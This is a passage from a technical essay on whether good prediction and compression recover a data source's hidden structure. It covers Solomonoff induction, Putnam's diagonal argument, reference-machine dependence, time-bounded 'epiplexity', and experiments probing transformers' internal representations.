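The direction of cause and effect can also be impossible to tell from observations alone. Suppose two lamps are each on half the time and match 90% of the time. The red lamp might control the green one through an unreliable wire, the green lamp might control the red one, or a hidden switch might control both. All three arrangements can produce the same records, and the best code for each uses about 1.47 bits per pair of readings. But if we force the red lamp on, the green lamp will be on 90% of the time under the first arrangement and 50% under the other two.

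Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a model can fit observations without identifying a unique causal structure. Identifying one takes further assumptions, interventions or other information. The data may supply some of this. If the records state when someone forced the red lamp on, the distribution includes the results of that intervention, and a good compressor has to predict them. It can then learn how the lamps respond to the recorded interventions, though not necessarily to others.

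### Looking inside networks with a known source

These arguments concern what good prediction requires. Training might still lead networks to represent a source's hidden states, and researchers can check this when they designed the source themselves.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) quote Sutskever's remark about "the underlying reality" as a natural but informal intuition. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on the output of hidden Markov models with three to five states. For every input sequence, they calculated the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. They looked for a linear formula that would recover these probabilities from the network's internal activity.

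One of their sources has three hidden states and three symbols. Its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the formula recovered this fractal from the network's 64 internal values per position. A formula fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the input sequences, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fractal was not an artifact of fitting the formula.

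For this source, though, belief states that are far apart also tend to give different predictions for the next symbol, and the network has to represent those predictions anyway. The same problem would arise with the two-state source above, because the probability of being in B is twice the probability of a 1, so a formula for either one also gives the other.

Another of their sources avoids this. It repeatedly outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. An observer who knows where each group of three starts and has seen its first bit will consider 0 and 1 equally likely for the second, whatever the first was. But the first bit matters for predicting the third. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect linear fit), but matched distances between next-symbol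 predictions much less well, with an R² of 0.31. The information about belief states was spread over several layers of the network.

This is good evidence that a network trained only to predict the next symbol can also learn about later ones, which is the second rung of the ladder. Shai and colleagues explain that a distinction that doesn't matter for predicting the next symbol may matter for predicting a later one, so a network that discards it will eventually predict worse.

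It is weaker evidence for the fourth rung. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process, and Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent beliefs about the states of a minimal one, whichever mechanism produced the data. They also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the three-bit source perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require the linear representation they found, which resulted from training. They also did not test whether the network calculates its beliefs by anything like Bayes's rule.

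Later experiments used more complicated sources. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent hidden processes and merged their outputs into single tokens, so no token revealed its five parts. Representing every combination of hidden states would have taken 135 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation, while tracking the processes separately would have taken 10. The trained network used about 10, having found the five parts from the statistics of the tokens alone.

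Even when the researchers made the processes interact so that no exact separation was possible, networks still learned separate parts early in training. This made them somewhat less accurate, and they added the missing dimensions only gradually. The tendency to learn separate parts therefore did not come only from the data. If we find neat components in a partly trained network, the source may be less neatly divided than the network.

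*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text that resembles ordinary English. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable with eight values nudged the model's internal activity. The values were arranged in a ring, and at each token the variable had a 5% chance of moving to a neighbouring value. Jerpelea then trained a smaller network on the text alone. A linear formula applied to the smaller network's activity picked the correct value 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew everything about how the text was made and 12.5% for random guessing.

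Most of this success didn't depend on learning the ring order. A control network trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other value still reached about 52% on the ring text. The formula accounted for 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs for the main network and 41% for the control. But the main network had also learned something about the order in which the hidden variable moves through its values. Of the 2,520 possible ways to arrange eight values in a ring, the true one fitted the main network's internal representations best, while in the control networks it ranked near the middle. The main network's record of the variable's current value was still far from complete.

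### Good predictions without the map or the law

Keyon Vafa and colleagues got less favourable results with two other kinds of source. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City. The networks almost always proposed legal turns. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' routes, it contained many streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets. For networks trained on shortest routes, forcing a detour on 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

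The researchers' tests use the same idea as causal states. Two routes that bring a taxi to the same junction, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations, but the networks often treated them differently. A network can pass the simpler test of proposing legal turns without telling junctions apart, because many junctions allow the same next turn.

A defender of the strong claim can reply that predicting legal turns is a much lower standard than optimal compression. A perfect predictor has to distinguish any two situations with different futures, so it could not confuse junctions in this way on routes that occur in the data. Shortest routes also contain no detours, so the training data didn't constrain what the networks would predict after one. Networks trained on random walks through the city, which cover far more situations, recovered the map much better and coped better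 with detours. The failure therefore shows more about high scores on limited data than about perfect prediction, although such scores are usually the only evidence we have.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fit its answers. The formulas they found bore little resemblance to Newton's law of gravitation and differed between samples of solar systems. The researchers concluded that the network relied on rules of thumb specific to its task instead of a general law.

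Further training of this kind shows what a network can readily reuse, but it may miss knowledge the network holds in another form. There is also reason to expect the result even from an excellent predictor, because Kepler's laws are enough to predict undisturbed orbits and don't involve forces. Something like Newton's law would help a compressor more on data where Kepler's laws fail, such as the path of a comet that passes close to Jupiter.

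## Can any real method be universal, and does the choice of programming language matter?

Solomonoff's M eventually gives the right probabilities for every computable source, even when the mechanism behind them stays hidden. But no program can calculate M, so no compressor we can run has this guarantee. M also depends on the choice of universal machine, and two versions of it can make opposite predictions from the same data. Defenders of the theory have a reply to each problem, but the replies conflict.

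### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticized Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam held that an adequate method must eventually detect every computable pattern, as working scientists would, and that a program must be able to carry it out. He proved that no method of Carnap's kind can meet both conditions.

Take any computable predictor of heads and tails, and build a sequence against it one symbol at a time. Before each symbol, run the predictor on the sequence so far. If it gives heads a probability above 1/2, make the next symbol a tail. Otherwise, make it a head. A program can follow these instructions, so the sequence is computable. Yet the predictor never gives the symbol that comes next a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit on every symbol. A predictor that runs the same construction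 loses nothing. (If a program can only approximate the predictor's probabilities, it can still always find a symbol with a probability below 0.51, which is enough.)

Laplace's rule, for example, gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the first flip, so the first symbol is H. It then gives heads 2/3, so the second is T. After one head and one tail, the probability of heads is 1/2 again, so the third is H. It then rises to 3/5, so the fourth is T. The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is therefore HTHTHT... A predictor that keeps separate counts for each context soon learns this alternation, but another sequence defeats that predictor. Adding each new sequence to a predictor's list of candidates only produces another predictor, and a different sequence defeats that one too.

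Ryabko's averaged code is also computable, so there is a computable sequence that it fails to compress. Every pattern in that sequence must occur as often as it would in fair coin flips, because otherwise the code would compress it. The code therefore still reaches the entropy rate of every stationary ergodic source, but it compresses this sequence, which a program can generate, no better than noise.

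Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a simple computable method could at least learn to predict every sequence in a large set of simple ones. The diagonal argument limits this too, because a program can generate the sequence that defeats a predictor using only the predictor and a short loop around it. That sequence is therefore hardly more complex than the predictor. It follows that a computable predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to a million bits must be nearly a million bits long itself.

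Putnam thought that ordinary scientific practice escapes the argument. Scientists consider hypotheses as people propose them and keep the first one that fits, so they will eventually accept any true computable hypothesis that someone proposes. Sterkenburg (2018) replies in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that this method relies on an outside supply of hypotheses. No program can generate a supply that includes every computable hypothesis and nothing else. A Bayesian mixture with access to the same supply would also succeed.

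### How M avoids the argument, and how it returns

Levin's semimeasures avoid the argument in the same way as programs that may never answer. Suppose a program could list every computable function that turns each whole number into a whole number: f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then g(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1 would also be computable, but it would be missing from the list because it differs from each fᵢ at i. So no program can list all these functions. But a program can list all computable functions if we include those that are undefined for some numbers because their programs run forever. The function g can then be on the list, say as f₇, without contradiction, because g(7) is undefined.

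Levin's class likewise includes candidates whose programs stop printing, which is why it can contain M.

M is still not computable. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this by contradiction in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. If a program could calculate M, we could use it to compute a sequence in which M gives each symbol a probability of at most 1/2, given the symbols before it. M's probability for the first t symbols would then be at most 2^(−t). But if the program for this sequence had 1,000 bits, dominance would mean that M's probability could never fall below 2^(−1000). This contradicts the first bound, which puts the probability at 2^(−1001) or less after 1,001 symbols.

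Estimates of M(x) only rise as we find more programs for x, but predictions are harder to approximate. The probability of a head after x is M(xH)/M(x), and our estimate of this ratio can rise or fall as we find more programs. Suppose our estimates of M(xH) and M(x) are 0.08 and 0.10, which gives an estimated probability of 0.8. If we then find a program of weight 0.06 that continues x with a tail, the estimate of M(x) rises to 0.16 and the estimated probability of a head falls to 0.5.

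M's predictions are therefore limit computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value. But we never know how close the current estimate is, or whether the next revision will go up or down. Leike and Hutter compare this to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any time for a provisional answer.

Leike and Hutter also proved that no program can approximate M's predictions with estimates that only ever rise. Their proof uses a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before, but M's probability for the repeated bits does not converge to 1. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof that is closer to Putnam's. It assumes that such estimates exist and builds a sequence that starts with a run of heads. M's predictions converge to the truth on every computable sequence, so after enough heads M gives another head a probability above 1/2. A program that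 uses the estimates to check all run lengths in parallel will eventually confirm this for one of them, and the confirmation is final because the estimates never fall. The sequence has a tail at that point, then another run of heads until the program finds the next place for a tail. Repeating this step forever produces a computable sequence on which M keeps giving heads a probability above 1/2 just before a tail, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem.

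To use M, we have to decide when to stop revising an estimate and act on it. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If no program can make it, the procedure is not an algorithm. Accepting every limit-computable predictor as a legitimate method would not give us a best one either, because with an oracle for the halting problem we can repeat Putnam's construction against any of them. Sterkenburg shows that the same happens at every higher level of computability.

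Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the least we should require of a theoretical ideal, since an ordinary computer can't even approach anything that lacks it. M is limit computable, but a version that leaves out every program that eventually stops printing may not be, depending on the universal machine.

### The invariance theorem and its constant

The length of the shortest program for a string depends on the universal machine, much as the length of ordinary software depends on the programming language. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a limit on this dependence in the 1960s. By their invariance theorem, for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

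K on U ≤ K on V + c

The constant is the length of an interpreter, a program for U that simulates V. If we put the interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x, U prints x. If the interpreters in both directions are each 1,000 bits long, the complexity of a billion-bit file differs between the two machines by at most 1,000 bits, or a millionth of a bit per bit of the file.

Once we have chosen two machines, the constant is the same for every string. But for any given string, we can find two machines whose complexities for it differ by as much as we like.

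For example, let s be a particular record of a million fair coin flips, and let U be an ordinary universal machine on which s has a complexity of about a million bits. We build a second machine, V, that contains s. If V's first input bit is 0, it prints s and then heads forever. If the first bit is 1, it runs the rest of the input on U. V is universal because it can run any program for U with a 1 added to the front. But its shortest program for s followed by endless heads is one bit long. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because an interpreter for V on U has to contain s and is therefore about a million bits long.

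V's version of M starts with half of its weight on s. If the first ten flips match s, it gives the eleventh flip of s a probability above 99%, while U's version still predicts as if the flips were random. If the match was a coincidence, V's error ends quickly, because the two versions make identical predictions after the first flip that differs from s. V's total log loss is never more than one bit above U's.

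Other machines make predictions worse for a long time. A third machine, W, checks whether its input starts with a million zeros. If it does, W runs the rest on U. If a 1 comes sooner, W outputs everything after that 1, writing H for 0 and T for 1. W is also universal, but it puts nearly all its weight on fair coin flips. If the source produces only heads, W's version of M gives heads a probability of about 1/2 for roughly the first million flips.

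The convergence theorem holds for all three machines, but its bound is proportional to K(μ), which depends on the machine. The table gives K(μ) for two sources, assuming that U needs 20 bits to print heads forever. The resulting bound on M's total squared error is in brackets.

| Machine | Source prints only heads | Source prints s, then only heads |
|---|---|---|
| U (ordinary) | 20 bits (7) | about 1,000,000 bits (347,000) |
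| V (s built in) | 21 bits (7) | 1 bit (0.35) |
| W (favours coin flips) | 1,000,020 bits (347,000) | about 2,000,000 bits (693,000) |

Similarly, if a program for the distribution of English takes a gigabyte on an ordinary machine, the limit for English is about 2.8 billion. On a machine with that program built in, the limit is 0.35, because the machine contains the knowledge before any data arrive.

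### Does M justify Occam's razor?

Leike and Hutter, citing Rathmanner and Hutter, write that Solomonoff's theory "arguably solves the induction problem", the problem of what justifies predictions from past experience. In discussing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, Li and Vitányi's textbook describes low Kolmogorov complexity as an objective and absolute definition of simplicity. Since M favours continuations with short programs, and its predictions converge to the truth, a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth.

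Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that this conclusion only repeats an assumption. Since M is also a Bayesian mixture, choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing its weights. Any such mixture converges to the truth if the true source is on its list, whether or not the weights favour simple candidates. If the predictor with 99 candidate biases gave the true one a weight of one in a million, its redundancy limit would rise from 6.6 bits to 20, but its predictions would still converge. On this view, M succeeds because it dominates every computable source and we have assumed that the source is computable.

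Even the link between short programs and high probability depends on how we define M. With fair coin flips as input, all programs of the same length are equally probable. Rathmanner and Hutter relate this to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities we have no reason to distinguish. But we could instead use flips of a coin with a 70/30 bias. Sterkenburg points out that the set of priors we get from all suitable universal machines would be exactly the same, although two programs of equal length may now have very different probabilities.

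A weaker form of Occam's razor still holds. The weights on an infinite list can't add up to more than one, so only finitely many candidates can have a weight above any given positive level, such as one in a million. Every such mixture therefore gives very little weight to nearly all of the very complex candidates. Weighting by simplicity also makes M learn faster when the source has a short program on the chosen machine. But we can't conclude from either fact which of two given theories to prefer, or why the world's sources should have short programs on our machine. Sterkenburg's objection succeeds against the claim that the convergence theorem justifies Occam's razor, but it doesn't show that a preference for simplicity is a bad assumption.

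### Is there a natural machine?

In practice, it is reasonable to exclude machines that look contrived, such as V and W. Ordinary programming languages can usually imitate one another with interpreters that are short compared with a large data set, so the choice among them would matter little. But excluding contrived machines requires a standard for what counts as ordinary.

Such a standard is hard to state without already assuming which patterns to expect. Suppose printing heads forever takes 20 bits on U. A second machine has "a million heads, then tails forever" built in as a one-bit program, and needs 21 bits to print heads forever. After a million heads, the version of M based on U predicts another head, while the version based on the second machine favors a tail by about a million to one. On the second machine, "heads forever" is the more complicated rule, even if the switch to tails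 seems arbitrary to us. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised the same difficulty for induction in general, since any data fit many patterns and something other than the data has to determine which to extend.

Solomonoff long considered the dependence on a choice of machine a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine. He later came to see the choice as unavoidably subjective and as a way to include prior information. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), he found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information. Carnap's views had changed in a similar way. In 1950 he favoured one measure of evidential support, but by 1952 he had replaced it with a range of measures from which the user had to choose.

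*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* proposes the universe itself as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. This would remove the arbitrary choice of machine, but we would need the laws of physics to calculate the volume, and we learned those laws by induction. The proposal therefore can't be a starting point for someone who knows nothing yet about the world. Markus Müller's attempt to remove the dependence mathematically also failed. Sterkenburg quotes his 2010 conclusion that there is "no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence".

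### Approximating the ideal

Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that M could serve as a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. We can't compute M, but we can approximate it by limiting the length and running time of the programs it considers. The approximation approaches M as we raise these limits. Defenders can add that other fields also use unreachable ideals, such as the perfectly rational reasoner in philosophy.

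Sterkenburg objects that every computable method counts as an approximation in this sense. For example, we can build a universal machine like V that runs Laplace's rule if its first input bit is 0 and imitates U if it is 1. If we limit programs so strictly that only the first option remains, the approximation to M is Laplace's rule. We could do the same with a predictor that has a coin's bias backwards, so the fact that a method approximates some version of M is no reason to use it.

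If we fix an ordinary machine first, the trick no longer works, and higher limits do bring us closer to that machine's M. But the theory gives no way to choose the machine, or to identify which approximations do well on the amount of data we have. M's distinctive merit is that it converges for every computable source, and no computable approximation does this, so Sterkenburg thinks the advice amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible. He considers it more useful to ask what a learning method assumes about its data and when those assumptions hold.

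Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that the two standard replies also conflict. Defenders say that the choice of machine is harmless because different versions of M converge with more data, and that M's uncomputability is harmless because we can use computable approximations. But these approximations need not converge with one another, so the first reply may not hold for them.

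Putnam's construction shows how two computable predictors can disagree forever. Let p be a computable approximation to M, and let z be the computable sequence constructed so that p never gives its next symbol a probability above 1/2. Let q be a second computable predictor, a mixture that puts half its weight on p and half on "the sequence is z". If the source prints z, then p gives the first ten symbols a combined probability of at most 1 in 1,024. From then on, q has more than 99.9% of its weight on z and predicts each next symbol almost with certainty, while p still gives it a probability of at most 1/2. Any two versions of M would come to agree on this source, because both converge to the correct predictions.

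Defenders must therefore give up one of the replies. If they use computable approximations, they can't rely on more data to remove the effects of an arbitrary starting point, because convergence for every computable source requires a method that nobody can carry out.

The dilemma is a serious problem for the claim that Solomonoff's theory solves the problem of induction, but less serious for someone who wants a good predictor for a limited class of sources. For example, the predictions of two computable mixtures over Markov sources will converge on data from any source that both include, even if their initial weights are very different, though they can keep differing on other sources.

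## What does a compressor learn when its computing time is limited?

A predictor counts as computable even if it would need longer than the age of the universe to predict one symbol. Practical compressors have to finish in hours or days, so what they learn can differ from the source's rules. Some simple sources produce data from which no fast compressor can learn anything. Other simple sources produce data that a fast compressor can predict well only by learning more than the source's rules contain.

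### Data that only look random

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. A program is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. The generator is secure if every fast yes-or-no test answers yes almost equally often on its output and on real coin flips, so no fast program can predict the next bit of the output noticeably better than chance.

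Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but they do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Modern cryptography also assumes that one-way functions exist. A common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key.

Suppose a generator stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. There are only 2^256 possible outputs, so the source's entropy is at most 256 bits. A program that prints the string needs only the generator's code and the seed, perhaps a few thousand bits. Solomonoff's M would therefore make at most a few thousand wrong predictions on the entire string. But the obvious way to find the seed is to try every one, and a machine that tested 10^24 seeds per second would need about 10^45 years.

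No fast compressor can shorten the generator's output much on average, because any compressor can be used as a test. Suppose the test returns yes when the compressor saves at least 10 bits. On coin flips this happens with probability at most 1/1,024, and it can't happen noticeably more often on the generator's output, or the test would tell the two apart. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the average saving by adding up the probabilities of saving at least one bit, at least two bits and so on. If no fast test's rate of yes results differs by more than ε between coin flips and the generator's output, the average saving on n bits of output is at most 1 + nε bits. With ε at one in a billion, a fast compressor saves an average of at most 1.001 bits out of a million.

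The best fast compressor therefore treats the string as coin flips and gives every bit a probability of 1/2. These probabilities are wrong almost everywhere, because the first few hundred bits almost certainly determine the seed, and every later bit then has a true probability of 0 or 1. The compressor doesn't reach even the first rung of the ladder, although no other fast compressor can beat it by more than about a bit. This is consistent with the earlier result that a compressor whose code length is near the entropy has nearly correct probabilities, because this compressor uses almost a million bits more than the entropy. But someone who sees only the string has no practical way to detect that excess.

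When a good compressor can't shrink data any further, what remains may be noise, or it may be the output of a simple process that is too hard to work out. Encrypted messages, for example, are as incompressible as noise for every practical compressor, whatever their content.

### Separating structure from noise

Kolmogorov's minimal sufficient statistic divides a string into a regular part and a random remainder. Moshe Koppel's 1988 measure, called sophistication, is the size of the regular part. In one version, it is the length of the shortest description of a set in which the string is a typical member. A million coin flips and a million heads both have low sophistication, because "all strings of a million flips" and "the string of a million heads" are short descriptions.

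Sophistication is defined with unlimited computing time, so by that measure our pseudorandom string is a short program plus 256 random bits. Finzi and colleagues also note that nobody can prove that a particular string has high sophistication. Chaitin showed that a given formal system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain limit, often no more than a few thousand bits. The same applies to sophistication.

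Another version of sophistication looks for a short program that turns some further input into the string, with the program and input together nearly as short as possible. The program must halt on every input. This rules out a general-purpose interpreter, which could otherwise count as the "structure" of every string, with the input holding all the information specific to that string. Simply adding a time limit makes this measure useless, because an interpreter with a timer always halts. Every string then has the same very low sophistication.

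Finzi and colleagues avoid this by measuring the structure in a distribution instead of a single string. They call their measure epiplexity, for "epistemic complexity". It uses a two-part code, as MDL does, but allows only programs that can, within a time limit T, calculate the probability of any string and also produce random samples. Among these programs, we choose the P that minimizes

(length of P) + (average of log₂(1/P(x)) over the source's strings)

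The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the source. The second term for this program is the time-bounded entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. For strings of a million bits, the values are roughly as follows:

| Source | Entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | very small |
| HTHT… or THTH…, equally likely | 1 | 1 | very small |
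| Pseudorandom bits from a 256-bit seed | 256 | 1,000,000 | very small |

The last row follows from a theorem in the paper. For n pseudorandom bits, the time-bounded entropy is at least n − 2 − nε, and the epiplexity is at most nε plus a constant. The second bound follows from the first. A program that treats every string as coin flips has a total description length of n plus its own short length, and the best program's total can't be larger. The time-bounded entropy takes up nearly n of those bits, which leaves only a few for the program.

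Proving that any source has high epiplexity is harder. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues show that some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n, but the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20. They acknowledge that this growth is far slower than what they see in natural data, so the case for large amounts of structure depends on examples and experiments.

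### How a model can be longer than its source

With unlimited time, a predictor never needs a program much longer than the source's, because it can run the source's program on every possible random input and add up the probabilities of the results. The perfect predictor for the source with two hidden states needed unlimited memory, but its program was still short. When time is limited, a predictor may need shortcuts, which can make its program longer.

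The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a standard example. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. Although this rule covers only individual cells and their neighbours, many starting grids develop larger objects, including blocks that stay still, gliders that travel diagonally and guns that fire gliders.

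An observer with enough time can predict the grid after a thousand steps by applying the rule a thousand times, while one with less time can look for gliders instead. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after a thousand steps it will have moved 250 cells, unless it hits something. A program that predicts in this way needs a catalogue of objects, their speeds and the results of their collisions, which is much longer than the rule. The catalogue grows with the board, because more kinds of object are worth including on a larger one. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the best fast predictor must work like this, and they expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the objects.

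Mathematics may be another example. The commentary *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* considers the set of all theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A short program can generate them by running the checker on every possible string. A predictor without time for this would probably do better with a longer program that contained the most reusable ideas in mathematics. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program can play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end, but this would take far too long. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, plays at a superhuman level in reasonable time, using a network with tens of millions of parameters.

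Sutskever's detective novel is another example. The novelist can choose the culprit and then invent the clues, while the reader has to work backwards from the clues to the culprit. A good predictor may therefore need methods of inference that the source never used. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no general limit on how much longer the best fast model can be than the program that generated the data, but they have not proved this.

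These arguments support Sutskever's view that good prediction can require more than surface statistics. They don't show that the predictor recovers the mechanism. A catalogue of gliders is a program for approximating the distribution, the third rung of the ladder, but it doesn't contain the rule for when a cell lives or dies.

### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all fast programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information each has absorbed. Their simpler method uses the training loss. For each token, they take the network's loss when it first processes the token and subtract the final network's loss. These differences add up to the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss starts at 5 bits per token, falls steadily to 3 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the area is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000,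 or one million bits. Random data give an area of zero because the loss never falls, and trivial data give a small area because it falls almost at once. For the KT rule on n coin flips, the area is about ½ log₂ n bits, the number Rissanen derived for encoding one parameter.

This works because someone who receives the data encoded during training can repeat the training and so recover both the data and the final network. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the data with the final network should leave the bits that describe the network. But both numbers are upper limits on the lengths of the shortest descriptions, so their difference may be too high or too low. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit.

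A second method, requential coding, avoids both problems. A teacher network trains on real data, and a student network trains only on samples from the teacher. The sender and receiver have identical copies of the student and use shared pseudorandom numbers to generate the same list of candidate samples from it. The sender only has to specify which candidate to train on next, which takes about as many bits as the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. Adding up the bits for every training step gives the length of an actual code for the student.

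The loss-curve estimates are typically several times larger than the requential ones, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) used the requential method on transformers trained on 5 billion tokens of each kind of data. The networks absorbed little from random or repeating strings, much more from images and the most from text. One weakness of the method is that the code length can only grow during training, so it includes information the network has since forgotten.

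Under the requential method, only a tiny share of the information in text, photographs and chess games counted as structure. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was unpredictable detail. Finzi and colleagues also derive a formula for the amount of structure in larger data sets from published scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with more data and larger networks. With unlimited computing power and a trillion tokens, the formula gives about 11 gigabytes of structure for text and 0.6 gigabytes for images of 32 by 32 pixels. Ten times as much text would give about five times as much structure. On this estimate, networks don't approach a program of fixed length for English text, at least while the scaling laws hold.

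### Experiments with simple rules

To test whether simple sources can yield a lot of structure, Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so a table of eight bits specifies the update rule. The researchers trained transformers to take the state of a 64-cell row and predict its state 48 steps later.

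Under rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, the networks soon predicted the data almost perfectly, so the estimates of entropy and structure (epiplexity) were both low. Under rule 30, whose output looks random, the networks made no progress, so the estimated entropy was the highest possible and the estimated epiplexity was almost zero. Under rule 54, where patterns move and collide, the loss kept falling slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three programs that generated the data differ only in their eight-bit tables.

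These estimates depend on the kind of learner and show only what trained transformers extract from the data. A short program can calculate the answer for any of the three rules with 3,072 table lookups, far less work than running the networks. Given the starting state, rules 30 and 54 would therefore have little structure and almost no time-bounded entropy under the formal definition, which covers every program within the time limit.

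In another experiment, networks had to infer information that the program generating their data already had. The researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells and hid up to five cells of the starting state from the networks. Hiding h cells leaves 2^h possible starting states, so the lowest possible loss is h bits, and the networks reached it. The computation they needed grew exponentially with h, as it would if they tested each possible state against the output. The estimated epiplexity also rose with h, although the generating program only had to run the rule and delete a few cells.

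An easier version used sequences from Markov sources with eight symbols. Each sequence came with a table of the source's probabilities, with some, all or none of the rows missing. The best strategy is to use the rows provided and estimate the missing ones from the symbols seen so far, much as Ryabko's code does. The source does no such estimation, but the network's final losses matched this strategy. Epiplexity was higher when only some rows were missing, which required both methods, than when all or none were.

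Finzi and colleagues tested the argument about gliders by training one set of networks to predict rule 54's state after 64 steps directly, and another to write out the state after every four steps. With small amounts of computation, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as computation increased. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. The researchers infer that the direct networks had learned shortcuts based on moving patterns, while the step-by-step networks had found the simple rule. This is plausible, but code length measures only how much a network has learned, so it can't confirm that the networks learned those particular things. The step-by-step networks also had the advantage of training on the intermediate states. For natural data, however, the researchers expect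 more computation to reveal more structure.

### Does more structure help with new tasks?

If a network learns more structure from its training data, some of that structure may be useful elsewhere. The order of the data can affect how much structure the network learns, even though the total information in Shannon's theory is the same in any order. For example, a program that reads two large primes can easily predict their product, but one that reads the product first can't easily predict the primes.

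Finzi and colleagues tried this with chess games, giving some networks the moves followed by the final position and others the position followed by the moves. The second order is harder because the network has to infer how the game could have reached that position, and it led to higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, both kinds of network solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained on the harder order were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. So the networks that compressed their training data less well had learned something more useful for one of the two tasks. The researchers stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of its content, so a higher value doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task.

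Later work gives this link moderate support. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original paper, describes the link as "largely untested" until then. The researchers trained separate networks on five kinds of text and found that higher epiplexity went with better average scores on seven other tasks. The correlation was 0.88, but with only five data points its p-value was 0.05. They then built a method that chooses training text to increase epiplexity. Networks with 1.3 billion parameters scored an average of 43.3% with this method, 42.8% with the best existing method and 42.2% without selection. For smaller networks, the new method and the existing one were practically tied, at 39.5% and 39.4%.

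Su and colleagues also trained a generator network to write synthetic text with high epiplexity. Further training on this text raised another network's average score on language tasks from 73.9 to 76.7. But text from an untrained copy of the generator raised it to 76.0, so most of the gain didn't depend on epiplexity. The researchers note that the differences between the synthetic data sets are small compared with the variation between training runs.

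*PRECOCIAL* (2026) tested networks trained first on the output of small programs and then on ordinary text. Programs whose output had higher epiplexity led to better predictions of the text, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The final loss on the programs' output barely predicted perplexity on the text. But epiplexity was less useful for comparing similar programs. In two of three automated searches for good programs, the final program led to better predictions than an earlier candidate with higher epiplexity.

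*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static quantity that measures how much structure is available but not the resources needed to learn it in a finite time. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) objects that neither method of estimating epiplexity gives a signal that takes little compute and that a network could be trained on directly. Su and colleagues therefore had to use a substitute, and they have no proof that increasing it also increases epiplexity.

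## Do trained language models bear the claim out?

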